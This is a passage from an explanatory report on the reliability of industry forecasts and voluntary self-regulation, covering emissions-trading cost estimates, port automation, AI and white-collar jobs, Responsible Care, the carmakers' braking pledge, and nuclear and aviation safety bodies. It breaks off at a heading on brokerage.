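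Congress passed the law in 1990. It capped total emissions and let plants that cut more than required sell the surplus to other plants. EPA (1999) charted successive forecasts of the law's yearly cost in 2010, in 1990 dollars. The industry association forecast $7.4 billion in 1989, and EPA forecast $4.6 billion in 1990. By 1998, the research institute Resources for the Future put the cost at $0.87 billion. The association's forecast was about eight and a half times that estimate, and EPA's was about five times.

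EPA did not want to make its own programme look expensive, yet it overestimated the cost by $3.7 billion, more than half the association's error of $6.5 billion. Both failed to foresee the same developments. NAPAP's *National Acid Precipitation Assessment Program Report to Congress* (2005) explains that railroads, competing harder after deregulation, began to carry low-sulphur coal cheaply from Wyoming and Montana to plants further east. Scrubbers, which remove sulphur from smoke, cost about $280 per ton removed instead of more than $400.

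The remaining $2.8 billion could reflect bias, but part of it arises because the institute's figure assumed that plants could not trade emission allowances. NAPAP reports that the 1995 cuts cost about half what they would have under conventional rules. Doubling the 1998 estimate to remove the effect of trading gives about $1.7 billion, still less than a quarter of the association's forecast. The institute also chose to leave trading out, even though President Bush's plan included it. However, nobody had run such a market on that scale, and a cautious forecaster might have doubted that it would work.

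Weiss and Kong, who wrote for an advocacy group, compared the forecast with actual electricity prices instead. Addison had predicted rate increases of 5.5 to 13.1 percent in ten coal-burning states, and they point out that prices there fell by an average of 35 percent after inflation. This is a poor test because Addison was estimating what the law would add to rates, and rates can fall for other reasons, such as cheaper fuel, even when a law is expensive.

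For a later rule, the industry's figure was lower than the government's. EPA had predicted that limits on mercury from power plants would cost $9.6 billion a year. E&E News' *EPA air reg's price tag* (2021) reports that a consultant later put the actual cost at about $2 billion. The Trump administration nevertheless went back to the $9.6 billion figure in 2020 when defending its decision to remove the rule's legal basis. EPA (2021) then conceded that its forecast might have been too high by billions of dollars a year, and noted that a leading power-industry association had told it so. By then the utilities had already paid for the equipment, so they had little to gain from a high estimate.

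### Two studies of the same docks

Forecasts about jobs are harder to check, because people disagree about what to count. In 2022, port employers and the dockworkers' union on the American West Coast were negotiating a new contract, and each side paid for a study of the same two automated terminals, Long Beach Container Terminal and TraPac in Los Angeles.

The Pacific Maritime Association, which represents the employers, commissioned *Terminal Automation in Southern California* (Nacht and Henry, 2022). The study compares the hours terminals paid union members with those in 2015, which Nacht and Henry regarded as the last year before automated operations. By 2021, paid hours had risen by 31.5 percent at the automated terminals and by 13.9 percent at the conventional ones nearby. These figures exclude mechanics and guards. Automated terminals need more mechanics, so leaving them out probably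 makes the employers' result look weaker than it was.

*Someone Else's Ocean* (Flaming and Burns 2022), a study the union paid for, concluded that automation had eliminated 572 full-time-equivalent jobs a year at the two terminals in 2020 and 2021. Yet Michigan Public (2022) reported that the terminals laid off no union dockworkers in those years, because the union's contract guarantees base pay and cargo surged. The 572 must therefore be jobs that would have existed without the machines. At 2,000 hours a year each, they come to about 1.1 million hours, or 6 percent of the 19.5 million hours of cargo work at the two ports in a typical year.

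Both results can be true. In the employers' own study, the number of containers passing through the two terminals more than doubled while paid hours rose by 31.5 percent, so the labour needed for each container fell by at least a third. Handling the same cargo in the old way would have taken far more paid hours.

The studies disagree about whether the cargo would have come without automation. The employers say that the ports were running out of room and losing business to Canada and the East Coast, and that automation let them handle more on the same land. If so, the extra hours are a real gain. If the containers would otherwise have gone to the conventional terminal next door, the automated terminals took that work and did it with fewer people. Neither total shows which happened, and a boom in imports can hide either effect. The Congressional Research Service (2025) likewise said that growth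 or decline in trade may override the effect of automation on jobs.

Each side also made less well-supported claims. Nacht and Henry credit automation for the 11.2 percent growth in the union's registered workforce in Los Angeles and Long Beach, compared with 8.4 percent at other West Coast ports. But only two of the thirteen container terminals in Los Angeles and Long Beach were automated, so most of that growth could have happened at the others. The union estimated that two thirds of the longshore jobs at the Long Beach terminal had disappeared, according to LAist, but the terminal would not confirm a number. The estimate is hard to reconcile with rising paid hours unless it refers to jobs per container.

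In 2024 the Government Accountability Office (GAO) reviewed automation at American and foreign ports for Congress. It interviewed 34 stakeholders, 25 of them ports or terminal operators. A few said that automation had reduced the workforce, and a few said that it had let them expand while keeping as many workers or more. GAO reported both views but did not count jobs itself. Its interviews also help explain a disagreement about productivity. Flaming and Burns say that automated ports are 7 to 15 percent less productive than conventional ones, while the employers' study found that automated terminals moved up to twice as many containers per hour of paid labour. Two operators told GAO that their automated equipment was still slower than conventional equipment after several years. A slower crane can still move more containers per hour of paid labour if it has no operator in it.

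### Do robots create jobs?

The robot makers' Association for Advancing Automation has relied on a simpler comparison. In 2017 it said that customers in the United States had received 136,748 robots between 2010 and 2016, while manufacturing gained 894,000 jobs. Both numbers are sound, but the comparison starts at the bottom of a deep recession, as Benjamin Fairless's did in 1955. Starting in 2000 instead shows a loss of several million manufacturing jobs, but that doesn't prove that robots reduce employment, because Chinese imports and the recession account for much of the loss.

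In *Robots and Jobs* (2020), Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo divided the United States into 722 local labour markets and compared places whose industries were taking up robots with other places between 1990 and 2007. American firms might have bought robots because of local trouble that also destroyed jobs, so the economists used the spread of robots through the same industries in Europe to predict which places would be exposed. They estimated that, nationally, one more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of people in work by about 0.2 percentage points, or roughly 3.3 jobs per robot, and wages by about 0.4 percent. These national estimates depend on a model of how cheaper goods from one area benefit the others. Without that adjustment, the local losses were about twice as large.

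Other studies found no overall job loss. *Robots at Work* (2018), by Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels, examined 17 countries and found that robots raised productivity without significantly reducing total employment, although low-skilled workers' share of employment fell. In Germany, Wolfgang Dauth and colleagues (2021) found that robots eliminated factory jobs but new service jobs made up for them. Existing workers mostly kept their jobs, and the factories hired fewer young people.

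Researchers disagree partly because they count jobs at different levels, such as the firm or the industry. Michael Koch and colleagues (2021) followed Spanish manufacturers and found that firms that adopted robots increased their employment by around 10 percent, while competitors that did not adopt them lost jobs. An association that asks its customers how robots affected their employment will therefore get truthful reports of hiring, but it will miss the losses at competing firms.

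### The shortage of truck drivers

Trucking firms and developers of driverless trucks both argue that the trucks will displace nobody if too few people want to drive. This argument depends on a forecast of a driver shortage.

The American Trucking Associations, the main lobby for trucking companies, has published estimates of the driver shortage for two decades. A consultancy working for it put the shortage at 20,000 in 2005 and warned that it could reach 111,000 by 2014. The association's own estimate for 2014 was 38,000. In 2015 it projected a shortage of about 175,000 by 2024, but its estimate for 2023 was about 60,000. Both forecasts were roughly three times the association's own later estimates.

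The association presented these forecasts as what would happen if trends continued, and they may have helped change those trends, since many firms raised pay. Freight demand was also weak in 2023. But the forecasts were wrong twice, by the same amount and in the same direction, and they support the association's requests for younger interstate drivers and help with training, so the errors look more like bias than chance.

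Labour economists dispute the existence of a shortage as well as its estimated size. In the government's *Monthly Labor Review* in 2019, Stephen Burks and Kristen Monaco found that the market for truck drivers worked about as well as the market for other manual jobs, and that more people took up driving when pay rose. On this view, firms that cannot find enough drivers are paying too little. The association's chief economist, Bob Costello, replied that they had lumped all drivers together and that the shortage was among long-haul drivers at firms that carry full loads for hire. He was right that this part of the industry is different. But turnover at its large companies has often exceeded 90 percent a year, and many of the drivers who leave move to another trucking company. That points to hard, badly paid work more than to a lack of people able to do it.

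### AI and technical jobs

In 2024 Cisco, Google, IBM, Microsoft and several other companies formed the AI-Enabled ICT Workforce Consortium to study how AI would affect jobs in information technology. That July it reported that AI would change 92 percent of the 47 roles it examined to a high or moderate degree, and 37 percent of entry-level roles to a high degree. The consortium identified the skills employers asked for in advertisements on the jobs website Indeed, also a member, and judged how much generative AI would change the need for each.

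The utilities' 1989 forecast gave an amount and a date, so people could later see that it was wrong. The consortium's figure, that 92 percent of jobs will be transformed, doesn't predict how many jobs will be gained or lost, or by when. A programmer's job counts as transformed whether the work becomes more interesting or the employer needs half as many programmers, so the figure is consistent with any change in employment. The consortium's members sell AI and train people to use it, and the finding is good for both businesses.

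The consortium's 2025 update covered 50 roles in the G7 countries and found that 78 percent of them now called for AI skills. This figure is an improvement because it measures something that had happened, but as a share of roles, it could rise to 100 percent while the number of people in those roles fell.

Using payroll records, Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues at Stanford reported in 2025 that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 percent since late 2022, relative to less exposed occupations. Older workers in the most exposed occupations saw no similar decline. The consortium correctly predicted that entry-level roles would change, but it did not say there would be fewer of them.

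In November 2026, the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US published a wider count. According to Axios' *1m+ missing jobs*, they found that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than if its pre-pandemic trend had continued. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs. The gap came from reduced hiring rather than layoffs.

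The Burning Glass report reasonably treats AI as only a possible cause of the decline. The decline began only months after ChatGPT appeared, when few firms could have reorganised their work around it. Interest rates had risen sharply, and many companies had overhired during the pandemic. The 1.5 million figure also depends on how long the old trend would have lasted. The report covers white-collar work of every kind, so it can't test a claim about 47 technical roles.

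Like Munce's 1955 argument about attrition, it shows why a count of dismissals would miss most of the change. An association that reports few layoffs from AI in 2026 may be accurate, because companies don't record rejected applicants as job losses.

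## Statistics and experiments on voluntary programmes

An association that offers legislators a voluntary programme in place of a law is also predicting that its members will behave better in the programme than they would have without it. Researchers cannot observe the same firm both inside and outside a programme at the same time, so they need another comparison, and their results depend a good deal on which one they choose.

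### Why members differ from other firms

Suppose an industry has two kinds of plant. Old plants emit 100 tonnes of a toxic chemical a year and can cheaply cut a fifth of it. New plants emit 50 tonnes and can cheaply cut a tenth. The owners of the old plants, who get more complaints, join the association's programme, and the owners of the new ones don't. A year later each member's plant emits 80 tonnes and each non-member's plant emits 45. The association can truthfully say that its members cut pollution by twice the percentage that other firms did, and a critic can truthfully reply that members still pollute nearly twice as much. But the programme had no effect, because every owner made only the cheap cuts they would have made without it.

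Statisticians call this problem self-selection. It can also flatter a programme in another way, if careful firms join because they already meet its terms.

Researchers can adjust for differences they can measure, such as a firm's size and line of business, but not for a manager's attitude to safety. They can also compare each firm with itself before and after it joined, which removes the effect of anything about the firm that stays constant. But only the firms that joined or left during the study provide information in that comparison, and a firm may join in the same year that it decides to clean up for other reasons.

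A third approach uses what economists call an instrument, something that pushes a firm to join but affects the outcome in no other way. A coin toss that decided who joined would be ideal. Real instruments fall short of this, and much of the disagreement about voluntary programmes is about whether a particular instrument is valid.

### Responsible Care

Economists have studied the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme more closely than any other industry programme. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, as it was then called, adopted it in October 1989. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30 to 14 percent. The association required every member to take part and accept ten principles and six codes covering more than 100 management practices, from emergency planning to how customers handle products.

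The codes specified which procedures a firm should have, but not how much pollution it should cut. King and Lenox point out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that a firm could satisfy the pollution code by using less paper in its offices. Each firm assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". When King and Lenox wrote in 2000, the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

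King and Lenox examined 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms between 1987 and 1996, using the emissions data that plants must report to the Environmental Protection Agency. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, because they ranged from chlorine gas to food colouring. They estimated how much a plant of a given size and type would normally emit, and scored each plant by how far its emissions were from that estimate. The programme's members, 130 firms in 1990 and 160 in 1996, owned about a third of the plants.

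Dirtier, larger and better-known firms were more likely to join. From 1990 to 1996, members improved more slowly than non-members, measured relative to similar plants. The gap was small, about a ninth of a standard deviation of firms' yearly changes. When King and Lenox compared each firm's years as a member with its years as a non-member, chance could explain the gap, but few firms had changed status, so the test was weak.

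Their comparison of the years before and after 1990 is more informative. After allowing for other differences, they found that non-members' yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points once the programme began, while members' rose by less than 2. The difference remained when they compared each firm with itself over time. The industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the decade, but members were not the reason that improvement sped up.

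King and Lenox give several reasons for caution. Members may have reported their emissions more carefully, which would make them look dirtier at the start. They may also have made the easy cuts earlier. And the programme may have drawn the attention of regulators and campaigners to firms that had not joined. If this frightened those firms into cutting emissions, the programme helped clean up the industry, but comparing members with non-members would make it look like a failure.

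Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, dealt with self-selection more directly. They followed 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms from 1988 to 2001, and used characteristics of a firm's other plants as one of their instruments for membership. For example, a firm may join the programme because its plant in Texas has angry neighbours, which makes its plant in Ohio a member for reasons unconnected with Ohio. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted air pollution by about 16 percent relative to comparable plants. Pollution across the whole sample was falling by about 4 percent a year, so the increase at the average member plant was equivalent to reversing roughly four years of that decline.

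The instrument is invalid if trouble in Texas affects pollution in Ohio other than through Responsible Care membership. For example, a company might respond by moving its dirtiest process from Texas to Ohio, and the method would wrongly attribute the added pollution to Responsible Care. The 16 percent estimate is therefore less certain than the simpler finding, common to both studies, that membership did not reduce pollution.

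The same two economists, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, got a very different result for accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013) covers 2,963 plants over the same years and finds that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a fall of more than two thirds. Their instrument this time was regulatory pressure over pollution, which they assumed would lead firms to join without otherwise affecting their accidents. That is a fairly strong assumption, since a manager who expects pollution inspectors may well fix leaking valves, which could also prevent accidents.

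If both results are right, the programme worked on accidents but not on routine emissions. The theory of shared reputation predicts roughly this, since the public hears about explosions, while routine emissions appear in a government table that few people read.

### Why the answers differ

Economists disagree about voluntary programmes in general. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) describe a debate in which some researchers call such programmes quite effective and others, "with equal conviction", call them ineffective or harmful.

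Part of the explanation is that the programmes differ. An industry association ran Responsible Care, while the government ran the 33/50 programme, which asked firms to cut seventeen toxic chemicals by a third by 1992 and by half by 1995. But researchers have also disagreed about 33/50. Madhu Khanna and Lisa Damon concluded in 1999 that taking part led firms to cut their emissions. Martina Vidovic and Neha Khanna found in 2007 that emissions had fallen but that the programme had not caused the fall. Its effect was easy to overstate because the government launched it in 1991 but measured progress from 1988, and so could count three years of cuts that firms had made before the programme began.

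Any association in an industry that is improving anyway can report real progress in its first annual report by choosing a baseline some years before its programme started.

In 2002 an official of the chemical industry's association, by then called the American Chemistry Council, responded to King and Lenox's results by pointing out that it had replaced the old codes and added a compulsory security programme with outside checks, as the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reported. According to Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, a federal report credited the research with directly contributing to the reform of the association's voluntary programme. From 2005 every member needed certification by an independent auditor.

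The new rule also allowed a better experiment because it applied to all members at once, including those that would have preferred not to be checked. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* uses it to compare accidents at member and non-member facilities before and after 2005, with records from 1,460 facilities between 1995 and 2010. However, a firm that disliked the idea of an audit could leave the association, which reintroduces self-selection. Accidents are also rare, which makes a modest improvement much harder to detect than a large one. Suppose members own 500 plants and have 20 accidents a year. If certification prevented one accident in five, the yearly count would fall by four, but it would also vary by four or five through chance alone.

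Certification also covers only a firm's management system. An auditor, whom the firm chooses and pays, checks that the system is in place and working. The audit makes it harder for a firm to sign the codes and ignore them, but it doesn't commit the firm to any level of pollution.

### Promises and inspections

Responsible Care had no inspectors of its own, but government inspectors still checked its members' plants, some more than others. Jodi Short and Michael Toffel used that kind of variation in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), a study of American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Under a 1995 Environmental Protection Agency policy, a firm that found a violation in its own audit, reported it promptly and fixed it could avoid most of the penalty. A firm that used the policy also committed to policing its own operations. Short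 and Toffel asked which firms then complied better with the law.

Firms were more likely to keep their commitment to self-regulate when regulators watched them and their competitors closely. They were less likely to keep it if they had made it under an explicit threat of punishment or had a poor record of compliance. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can build on a firm's willingness to behave well but cannot replace ordinary enforcement.

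The finding about threats seems to conflict with the economic theory, in which threats make firms volunteer. But a firm that joins a programme to escape a penalty gets what it wanted by signing, whether or not it then carries out the programme. Another explanation is that regulators probably threaten firms they already suspect, and those firms might have done badly even without a threat.

Their results create a dilemma for regulators. In a companion paper, *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011), Toffel and Short found that regulators moved inspections away from firms that had reported their own violations. These firms improved on average, so inspecting them less was defensible. But if close inspection helps make firms keep their promises, an agency that rewards a promise with fewer inspections may gradually weaken it. The practical question for an association's programme is whether public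 inspections will continue after its members sign up.

### The carmakers' braking pledge

In March 2016, twenty carmakers promised NHTSA and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which car insurers fund, that they would make automatic emergency braking standard. The system detects an obstacle ahead and brakes if the driver does not. Together, the carmakers sold more than 99 percent of new cars in the United States.

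Under the voluntary commitment, at least 95 percent of each company's cars and lighter trucks were to have automatic emergency braking by the production year that began in September 2022. Companies had three more years to reach that share for heavier pickups and vans. In repeated runs towards a stationary target, the system had to slow the car by at least 10 miles per hour in a test at either 12 or 25 miles per hour, or by at least 5 in both tests. The car also had to warn the driver of a coming collision.

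Every year the agency and the institute named each company and published the share of its vehicles that had the system. In the 2017 figures, only four of the twenty (Tesla, Mercedes-Benz, Volvo and Toyota) had put it on more than half of their vehicles. By the end of 2020, ten companies had reached 95 percent, while several others were still below half. In 2023 the institute announced that all twenty had met the target for cars and lighter trucks.

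NHTSA had estimated in 2016 that the pledge would put the system on new cars three years sooner than a rule could. The institute calculated that the earlier rollout would prevent 28,000 crashes and 12,000 injuries. Consumer Watchdog, the Center for Auto Safety and Joan Claybrook, a former head of NHTSA, had petitioned for a compulsory standard in January 2016. They objected that nobody could enforce the pledge and that its test was far too easy. A system could pass by slowing a car from 25 to 15 miles per hour, even if the car still hit the vehicle in front. The pledge also did not require cars to detect pedestrians.

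In January 2017 NHTSA rejected the petition, saying it was already encouraging the technology by other means, of which the pledge was the most important. This is about as clear a case of a pledge forestalling regulation as the public record offers, though the agency might have been slow to write a rule anyway.

The infrastructure law of 2021 required NHTSA to issue a rule on automatic emergency braking, which it did in April 2024. From September 2029, new cars must be able to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at speeds of up to 62 miles per hour and detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness. The agency expected the rule to save at least 360 lives a year. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents most large carmakers, called the requirements practically impossible to meet with available technology and sued in January 2025 to overturn the rule.

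The pledge was seven years faster than the rule that eventually came, but part of that gap is a delay that the pledge itself helped to cause. The pledge also set a weaker standard than the rule. When the American Automobile Association tested four popular cars in 2022, their automatic braking systems avoided a stopped vehicle in 17 of 20 runs at 30 miles per hour but in only 6 of 20 at 40. The weaker standard still had value, since the institute's research found that cars with automatic braking had about half as many rear-end crashes as similar cars without it.

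The published figures show that the carmakers kept their pledge, but nobody knows how much of the spread of automatic braking it caused. The institute had already made automatic braking a condition of its best safety ratings, which carmakers like to quote in advertisements, and the parts were getting cheaper. All twenty companies signed, so there are no non-members to compare them with.

Researchers could check the carmakers' pledge only because it named a percentage, a date and a test, and applied to a product anyone can buy. The companies reported their own yearly percentages, but testing their cars could have exposed a false report, and an insurer-funded institute routinely buys and tests cars. Responsible Care promised "ongoing reduction" without a percentage, date or test, so researchers had to build their own measure from government data. Most of the AI companies' 2023 promises to the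 White House were similarly vague, and the companies' scores for keeping them ranged from 13 to 83 percent in the outside assessment *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025).

Precision cost the carmakers something too. The numbers that let outsiders confirm the pledge also let Consumer Watchdog show how little it demanded.

### Do pledges weaken support for a law?

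Forestalling depends on influencing what people think, and experiments can test that more easily than they can test effects on pollution. Malhotra and colleagues asked the American public, activists, and government officials about environmental laws. One of their two activist samples was 2,374 people connected with the Audubon Society, a bird conservation group. The other came from people who had signed an online petition asking Congress to act on climate change.

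*Supporting Information for Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2018) gives the wording of the survey questions, which covered bluefin tuna, car fuel efficiency, genetically modified food, insecticides, plastic packaging and wind turbines. The tuna question presents the case for and against a federal ban on bluefin sales and asks for an opinion. It then asks respondents to suppose that all tuna companies agree not to fish in part of the waters where bluefin live, and repeats the question about the ban. The pledge covers 40 percent of those waters in a strong version and 20 percent in a weak one. In another scenario, only half the companies agree.

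Pledges reduced the demand for a law in all three groups, even when the pledges were fairly modest. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry took part.

Some of the pledges were modest. In the question on cars, the proposed law required 60 miles per gallon by 2020, and the weaker pledge promised 40 for every new car. Existing rules already required carmakers to average about 38 or 39 across cars and light trucks. The case for banning genetically modified food was that it was unsafe and could disrupt the environment, but the companies offered to label it.

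Together, these two results suggest a problem for the public. If a weak pledge lowers demand for a law, and a pledge that everybody signs lowers it most, an association that wants to avoid a law does best by writing terms that its least willing member can accept. Theory suggested that associations would move towards such terms to avoid quarrels, and the experiments suggest that doing so also reduces demand for a law.

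Lower support for a law isn't necessarily a mistake, however. If companies already protect 40 percent of the tuna's waters, a ban would do less additional good, and a sensible person might decide that it no longer justifies the lost jobs. The wording encouraged this reasoning by telling respondents what the companies would do and sometimes what that would achieve. The wind-turbine question, for example, stated as fact that the companies' changes cut bird deaths by 25 or 60 percent. So the experiment measured how people respond to a pledge they have no reason to doubt. It can't distinguish people who would believe an empty promise from people who would reasonably accept voluntary action that works.

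People who answer a question, hear about a concession and then face the same question again may guess that the researchers expect their answer to change. Malhotra and colleagues tested for such reactions. Their activists were also volunteers. The researchers emailed 10,710 petition signers, and 1,722 clicked through.

Other studies have found similar effects. Dennis Kolcava, Lukas Rudolph and Thomas Bernauer found in a 2021 Swiss study that voluntary business initiatives can reduce public pressure to regulate what firms do abroad. *Nudging Out Support for a Carbon Tax* (2019), by David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein, tested a mild government measure instead of a company pledge. In six experiments, including one with people involved in making policy, support for a carbon tax fell when participants could also choose to enrol households in green electricity by default. The effect disappeared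 when the researchers disclosed how little the default would achieve and played down the cost of the tax. This suggests that people can discount a weak substitute if they are told it is weak.

### Experiments on AI

Recent experiments on AI and regulation are relevant to this question but don't directly test it. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, showed 2,142 Americans either favourable or unfavourable messages about AI's effect on the environment. The favourable messages made people more optimistic and lowered their support for regulation. An association could use that result, but the messages were about the technology's effects rather than its makers' promises about their own conduct.

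Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, asked 14,239 people in seven countries to choose between pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI. Each proposal favoured either innovation or safety, relied on either governments or technology firms, and worked either nationally or internationally. Proposals that put safety first had a 12-point advantage. Proposals that relied on governments had an advantage of only about 3 points over self-regulation by firms, so people chose them roughly 51 or 52 times in 100. For AI in the workplace, respondents had no clear preference between governments and firms, and Brazilians slightly preferred the firms.

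American polls are much more lopsided. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), voters preferred government-led safety standards to company-led ones by 62 percent to 24. The institute campaigns for AI safety, but other pollsters also find suspicion of the industry. In Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails*, 43 percent thought the rules that AI companies had proposed for themselves were mainly for the companies' benefit, and 9 percent thought they were mainly for the public's.

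Much of the difference comes from the method. A poll that asks who should set the standards invites people to express distrust. Lundgren and Tallberg's respondents had to weigh that distrust against other features of a proposal, and they cared far more about its purpose than about who ran it. An AI industry association might therefore win support for a self-regulatory scheme that looks strict about safety, even from people who say they want the government in charge.

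None of these surveys tests whether people want a law less after learning that AI companies have made a specific pledge. If the environmental results also hold for AI, the number of signatories should matter. The Joint Commitment of September 2026 has six, which leaves out many developers of capable models, including the Chinese laboratories that publish theirs for anyone to download. People who know about the missing firms should find the pledge less reassuring, though most people probably don't know about them.

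### From a questionnaire to a legislature

A survey respondent forms an opinion in seconds, alone, after reading a neutral description of the pledge. A legislator hears about the pledge from lobbyists, and from campaigners who say it is worthless. She may also trade her vote on the bill for a colleague's vote on something else. Most bills die because a committee never takes them up, and a change of several points in public support may not affect that decision. Officials who answer a researcher's survey are closer to the legislator's situation, but their answers do not affect their standing with donors, party leaders or voters.

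Surveys measure opinion moments after people hear of the pledge, before anyone could break it. A scandal two years later could leave the industry facing more anger than if it had promised nothing, but experiments of this type cannot detect that effect or measure how long an opinion lasts without advertising to sustain it.

A pledge can also make a law easier to pass. *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* (Dana and Nadler, 2019), a study of company practices such as selling cage-free eggs, explains that private action is usually expected to reduce support for a mandate because people think the private sector is already managing the problem. But when most companies have adopted a practice, a mandate costs them less, and those that have paid for it may want their rivals to pay too. Both effects seem to have influenced the regulation of automatic braking. In 2017, when the pledge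 was young, the regulator turned down a petition for a rule. In 2021, when more than half of the companies had already met the target and nobody could plausibly call the technology unaffordable, Congress ordered one.

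## Industries that police themselves: nuclear power, aviation, brokerage and oil drilling

Under Responsible Care and the carmakers' braking pledge, outsiders had to find out whether firms kept their commitments. The American nuclear, airline, brokerage and offshore oil industries have gone further and set up bodies that inspect member firms, collect their accident reports or fine them, with very different results.

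### Nuclear power

In March 1979 a reactor at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania partly melted. The presidential commission that investigated the accident called for strict government rules and told the industry to set and police its own standards of excellence as well. That December the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Three decades later the presidential commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill studied INPO as a possible model for oil companies. *Changing Business as Usual*, a chapter of its 2011 report, describes how the institute worked in 2010, when the country had 104 reactors at 66 sites.

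INPO inspected each site every two years with a team of about twenty people. A third were permanent staff, a third were on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other utilities for that one inspection. The team studied the plant's data for two weeks, then spent two weeks on site, where it also watched operators handle simulated emergencies. Managers had to respond to the team's report with a plan for each problem.

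Each plant received a grade from 1, the best, to 5. About 40 percent got a 1, and 10 to 15 percent got a 3 or 4. Once a year INPO's president gathered the chief executives of all 26 utilities in a private room and told them every plant's grade. An executive whose plant had a 4 had to explain it on the spot. INPO has no legal power to fine a utility, but a 5 meant a shutdown. No plant had received a 5 since the late 1980s.

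Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, the mutual company through which utilities insure their plants against damage, could see the grades and charged less for well-rated plants. It also required utilities to belong to INPO or show that they had equivalent oversight. This dealt with free riders, because a utility that quit would have put its insurance at risk, and no utility had ever left. Dues depended on the number of reactors, and the 2010 budget of $99 million came to a little under $1 million per reactor. INPO could therefore match industry salaries, which government inspectorates seldom can.

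INPO does not lobby. The utilities leave that to other associations, now mainly the Nuclear Energy Institute, so the people who grade plants do not also have to defend the industry in Congress.

Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the standard history of INPO's early years, describes how utilities that had kept to themselves before 1979 began to press one another to improve. Rees thought that INPO's influence rested on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors. The case of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania supports his view. INPO began reporting serious problems there in December 1984, including employees asleep on the job, and followed up with more inspections, meetings and letters. The NRC shut the plant in 1987. An industry panel that INPO convened then condemned the owner's recovery plan, and several top executives lost their jobs.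 More than two years of private pressure had not fixed the plant, and the executives left only after the government had closed it, though people in the industry remember the case as proof of INPO's power.

INPO gave its assessments only to the utilities' chief executives and site managers, although it met the NRC four times a year and told the agency about serious problems at particular plants. A campaign group, the Critical Mass Energy Project, sued to see reports that INPO had voluntarily given the NRC. It lost in 1992, when a federal appeals court ruled that the agency could withhold voluntary submissions of a kind the sender would not normally publish. Confidentiality probably makes managers franker with inspectors, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether the grades are right.

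In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking boric acid had eaten a hole about the size of a football into the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Only a steel lining less than half an inch thick still held in the pressure. The acid had been leaking for years, and both INPO and the NRC had inspected the plant in that time. NRC staff had drafted an order to shut the plant down for a check by the end of 2001, but the agency let the owner, FirstEnergy, run it until February. The NRC's inspector general later found that concern for the company's costs had influenced the delay. The secrecy of INPO's reports may not have made much difference here, since publishing them would have helped only if its inspectors had noticed the leak.

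### Aviation

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its way into Dulles airport, near Washington, and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier a United crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme the next year. Pilots distrusted an agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA has run the programme since 1976 with the FAA's money. NASA removes names from the reports before sharing them. A pilot who reports a mistake within ten days normally escapes a fine or suspension, even if the FAA learns of the mistake another way. The protection does not cover deliberate violations, crimes or accidents, or anyone the FAA has found in violation in the previous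 five years.

Waiving penalties for pilots who report their mistakes gives up less punishment than it seems to. Suppose pilots fly at the wrong altitude 100 times a month and the FAA detects five cases. If it punishes those five, pilots have a strong reason to keep quiet about the other 95. If it waives the penalty for anyone who reports, it might give up five suspensions and learn about sixty mistakes, twenty of them caused by the same confusing chart.

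Airlines run similar programmes, in which a panel from the company, the union and the FAA reviews each report. In the late 1990s the FAA, airlines, manufacturers and unions also formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, which studies the most common kinds of fatal accident and agrees on changes that airlines adopt voluntarily. The team estimates that the risk of dying on an American commercial flight fell by 83 percent between 1998 and 2008. From February 2009 to January 2025 no large American passenger airline had a crash that killed more than one person.

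But the improvement began long before the team existed. The Deepwater Horizon commission noted that major accidents fell from 14 or 15 a year in the 1950s to four or five by 1991, while the number of flights grew at least tenfold. The accident rate per flight therefore fell roughly thirtyfold or more, and jet engines, radar and better training must account for much of that.

A database is also no use unless somebody acts on it. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. In March the National Transportation Safety Board reported that helicopters and airliners there had come within a nautical mile of each other, with less than 400 feet of vertical separation, 15,214 times in just over three years. In 85 of those cases they had come much closer. The FAA had the data but had not moved the helicopter route.

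Protected reporting works for mistakes that frontline staff notice and want fixed, but much less well when a manufacturer has a commercial reason to hide a design fault. The FAA has let engineers employed by companies such as Boeing approve technical data on its behalf, a practice the Deepwater Horizon commission praised in 2011 as a good example of sharing experts. Boeing employees later did much of the certification work on the 737 MAX. Two of these aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, and Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about the flight-control software involved.

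### Brokerage

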